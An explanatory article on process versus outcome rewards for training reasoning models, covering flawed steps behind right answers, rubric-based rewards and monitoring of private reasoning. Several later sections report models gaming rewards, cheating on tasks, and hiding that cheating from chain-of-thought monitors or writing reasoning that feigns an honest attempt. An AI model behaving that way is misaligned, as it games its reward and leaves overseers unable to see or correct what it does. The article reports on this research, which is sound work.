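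Uesato and colleagues also found a way to get most of the benefit without having people judge individual steps. They trained another reward model using only whether each solution's final answer was right, then rewarded the solver with its scores. Wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. The reward model's scores matched people's judgements of steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a bad step can help to produce a highly rated result. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get better satisfaction ratings.

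Six months later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues compared reward models in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) by having each one pick the best of 500 solutions to a problem. Reward models trained on judgements of individual steps chose better than those trained on outcomes, whatever the amount of training data. A larger reward model supplied the judgements in place of people. When it judged each solution only as a whole, the reward models trained on its judgements did worse than those trained on steps but better than those trained by checking final answers. Lightman and colleagues suggest that their dataset may exaggerate the weakness of final-answer checks, because false positives may be unusually prominent in it.

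That experiment used the scores only to choose among finished solutions. Training a solver on the scores is riskier, because the solver changes in response to the judge's mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that reward models learn from imperfect examples, and that a solver trained directly on their scores can exploit their flaws without reasoning any better.

### Rewarding sound solutions

Mang and colleagues tried to make the judge harder to fool by giving it a separate rubric for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, which target the kinds of flaws the researchers had found in solutions with right answers. A rubric might require the solver to check that a number is not zero before dividing by it. A small reward model then scored each solution from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the scores to train a solver with 4 billion parameters. They trained a second copy the same way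 but based its reward only on whether the answer was right.

On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, verified pass@1024, which requires a right answer with reasoning that a judge accepts, was 26.7% for the outcome-trained model and 62.6% for the rubric-trained one. The flaws behind right answers also changed:

| Flaw | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
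| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%. The rise in the last row is less worrying than it looks, because the rubric-trained model wrote longer solutions and so had more chances to make a small slip in an otherwise coherent argument.

Gemini wrote the rubrics and also judged the final results, so the solver might have learned to write solutions that Gemini scores highly, whether or not they were better. Human annotators checked a sample of Gemini's verdicts and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model, so this is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Even among solutions that the small reward model scored 10 out of 10, 17.6% had flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues did not test Gemini as a direct scorer without rubrics, so some of the improvement may come from having a strong model as teacher.

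Ye and colleagues use step scores more cautiously, because they found that adding the scores to the outcome reward encourages the model to exploit the scorer. Their method, PROF, has the model write extra solutions, then discards some before training. It keeps the solutions with right answers that have the best average step scores. One version also keeps the solutions with wrong answers that have the worst average scores, so that training doesn't penalize a good argument for a mistake at the end. The reward still depends only on the answer.

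In a sample of 2,000 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model, Claude judged 26.28% of the right answers to have flawed reasoning. When PROF discarded the lower-scoring half of the right answers, it removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, a modest improvement on the 50% that discarding half at random would remove. This reduced the flawed share of the remaining right answers from about 26% to 18%. With the same amount of computing, PROF's final accuracy was almost two percentage points higher than ordinary training's.

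### When process rewards made reasoning worse

A process reward helps only if the grader can recognize good steps. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model (half a billion parameters) on grade-school word problems. Their process reward was the share of steps whose results matched a step in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions much longer than the reference.

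| Reward | Right answers (1,319 questions) | Logically valid reasoning (45 questions) | Average difference from the reference's number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |

The process-only model gave the most correct answers but the fewest valid arguments. It tended to write long solutions that repeated steps or digressed before returning to the problem. According to the paper's abstract, process-only training produces more valid reasoning, but these measurements show the opposite. This is probably because the reward checked each step separately, so a series of correct calculations could score well even if the steps contradicted one another.

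Adding a small outcome reward seems to have fixed much of this, but the evidence is weak. Palandye and colleagues trained each version once, and 45 questions is a small sample. Results also did not improve steadily across the mixtures. A reward of 10% process and 90% outcome produced 49.3% correct answers, fewer than the outcome reward alone.

### Better reasoning from answers alone

Palandye and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Xumeng Wen and colleagues that reaches the opposite conclusion from most of this work. Its title states that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards "implicitly incentivizes correct reasoning". Using a measure much like verified pass@k, Wen and colleagues found that rewarding final answers alone can also improve the reasoning.

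This result fits the formula above, since valid reasoning has an advantage whenever it reaches the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does. It is also compatible with the results of Mang and colleagues. For example, if a model starts with 20 sound solutions and 5 lucky ones in every hundred attempts, and outcome training raises these to 48 and 12, the model reasons soundly more than twice as often, but one in five of its right answers is still lucky.

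An outcome reward may be enough for a developer who wants more correct solutions to problems whose answers are hard to guess. It is a poor choice if people will rely on the model's explanation, or if the answers are easy to guess, recall or steal.

Proofs have no final answer to compare, so the reward usually has to depend on the reasoning. For its late-2025 model DeepSeekMath-V2, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model to find faults in proofs and used its scores to reward the model that wrote them. DeepSeek also trained a model to check whether the reported faults were real, since a grader that reports false faults would discourage good proofs.

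### Google's accidental penalty

The rewards discussed so far were meant to improve solutions. A developer might also be tempted to penalize a model for writing about cheating in its private reasoning, the text it produces before its reply. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (October 2026) described how Google accidentally did this, and gave it as an example of why the company doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

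Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any released model. During the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring the reasoning only by searching for those words would have thought that cheating was declining.

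If the number of cheats rose by the same 26%, every 1,000 at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. Those the model did not mention in its reasoning would have risen from 112 to about 459, while those it discussed openly would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Most of the damage was therefore new, hidden cheating.

Google compared this with a similar run in which it hid the reasoning from the grader. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The comparison doesn't show whether the penalty also caused the rise in cheating, because models often learn more shortcuts as training goes on.

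### Submitted solutions and private working

Google's experience doesn't count against marking proofs, because people want a submitted solution to be sound. If training teaches a model to justify a step it used to skip, the solution is better, whatever happened inside the network. Private working, however, is useful to an evaluator mainly as evidence of the solution path. If a model is penalized for a shortcut that appears in that text, it can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. A model that only stops mentioning the shortcut still uses it, and the evaluator loses the evidence.

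A developer can respect this difference by showing the grader only the final write-up and leaving the private working out of every reward. People and monitoring programs can still read the working, as long as their verdicts don't feed back into training.

The rubric experiment did not make this separation, because the reward covered all of the model's reasoning. The 71% fall in miracle steps therefore shows that the written derivations have fewer gaps. It is weaker evidence that the model stopped recalling answers, since it may have learned to write a plausible derivation of an answer it already had. Researchers could test this by changing a number in one of the new derivations and checking whether the final answer changes with it.

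A model's written reasoning may become misleading even when it isn't graded as part of the reward. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning. Some runs included a KL penalty, which is commonly used to keep a model's text close to what it would have written before training. In those runs, the models cheated while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A plausible explanation is that the original model would rarely have written openly about cheating, so the penalty discouraged such text even though nobody intended it to.

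Penalizing cheating has a similar weakness if the monitor misses some of it, because the penalty can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. Their method lets the model learn from the cheats the monitor detects, but confines the resulting changes to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments this also prevented cheats the monitor had missed, though they tested only small models and simple monitors.

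### Whether process rewards suppress unusual strategies

Uesato and colleagues argue that process rewards select for steps that people understand, while outcome rewards may lead a model to strategies that people find hard to follow. In one of their examples, chip design, a developer can reward a layout for using little power and space without knowing how to produce one, but needs expert knowledge to judge each decision along the way. If the best layout looks wrong to the experts, a process reward will steer the model away from it. Their experiments did not test this argument about incentives.

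GRPO can penalize a valid solution that receives partial credit, because it compares each solution's reward with the group's average. Suppose a model writes eight solutions. Four use the standard method correctly, one uses an unfamiliar but valid method, and three are wrong. An outcome reward gives all five correct solutions the same advantage, +0.77. Now suppose a process grader gives 1 to each standard solution, 0 to each wrong one, and 0.5 to the unfamiliar one because it can't follow part of the argument. The group's average is 0.56, so the unfamiliar solution has an advantage of −0.13, and training makes its method less likely to appear again.

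The design of the grader affects how often this happens. The reward Palandye and colleagues used is especially strict. One of their problems is to find the perimeter of a rectangle 20 feet by 15 feet. Suppose the reference solution doubles each side to get 40 and 30, then adds them to get 70. A model could instead add the sides to get 35, then double that to get 70. This solution is shorter and just as good, but only one of its two steps earns credit because 35 does not appear in the reference.

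PROF is gentler because it discards an unusual solution with low step scores, so the solution loses its reward but isn't penalized. However, PROF also marks down right answers that take a single step or very many. This is a sensible precaution against recall and rambling, but it also works against a one-line solution that depends on a real insight.

Mang and colleagues instructed Gemini to write rubrics that would accept any valid method. They still acknowledge that their reward model stays fixed while the solver improves, so it may come to undervalue "novel yet valid reasoning".

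Their results contain some indirect evidence about variety of methods. The rubric-trained model's ordinary pass@1024 on AIME 2024, which ignores the reasoning, was about 84%, compared with about 58% for the outcome-trained model. If the rubric had narrowed the model to a few routine methods, one might expect it to solve fewer problems over many attempts. But pass@1024 counts solved problems, and a model could solve more of them while using only the standard method for each.

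Outcome rewards don't guarantee variety either. If a model uses a method in 1% of its attempts, about 92% of groups of eight attempts won't include it. Training can't reinforce a solution that the model never wrote, but it rewards the common method on almost every problem where that method works.

A direct test would count how many different methods each trained model uses. Researchers could choose problems with several known solutions, train copies of one model with different rewards, and collect the same number of valid solutions from each copy. Experts could then group the solutions by main idea, without knowing which copy wrote each one. The problems should include some where the unfamiliar method is better, because a model loses very little by dropping a clumsy method.
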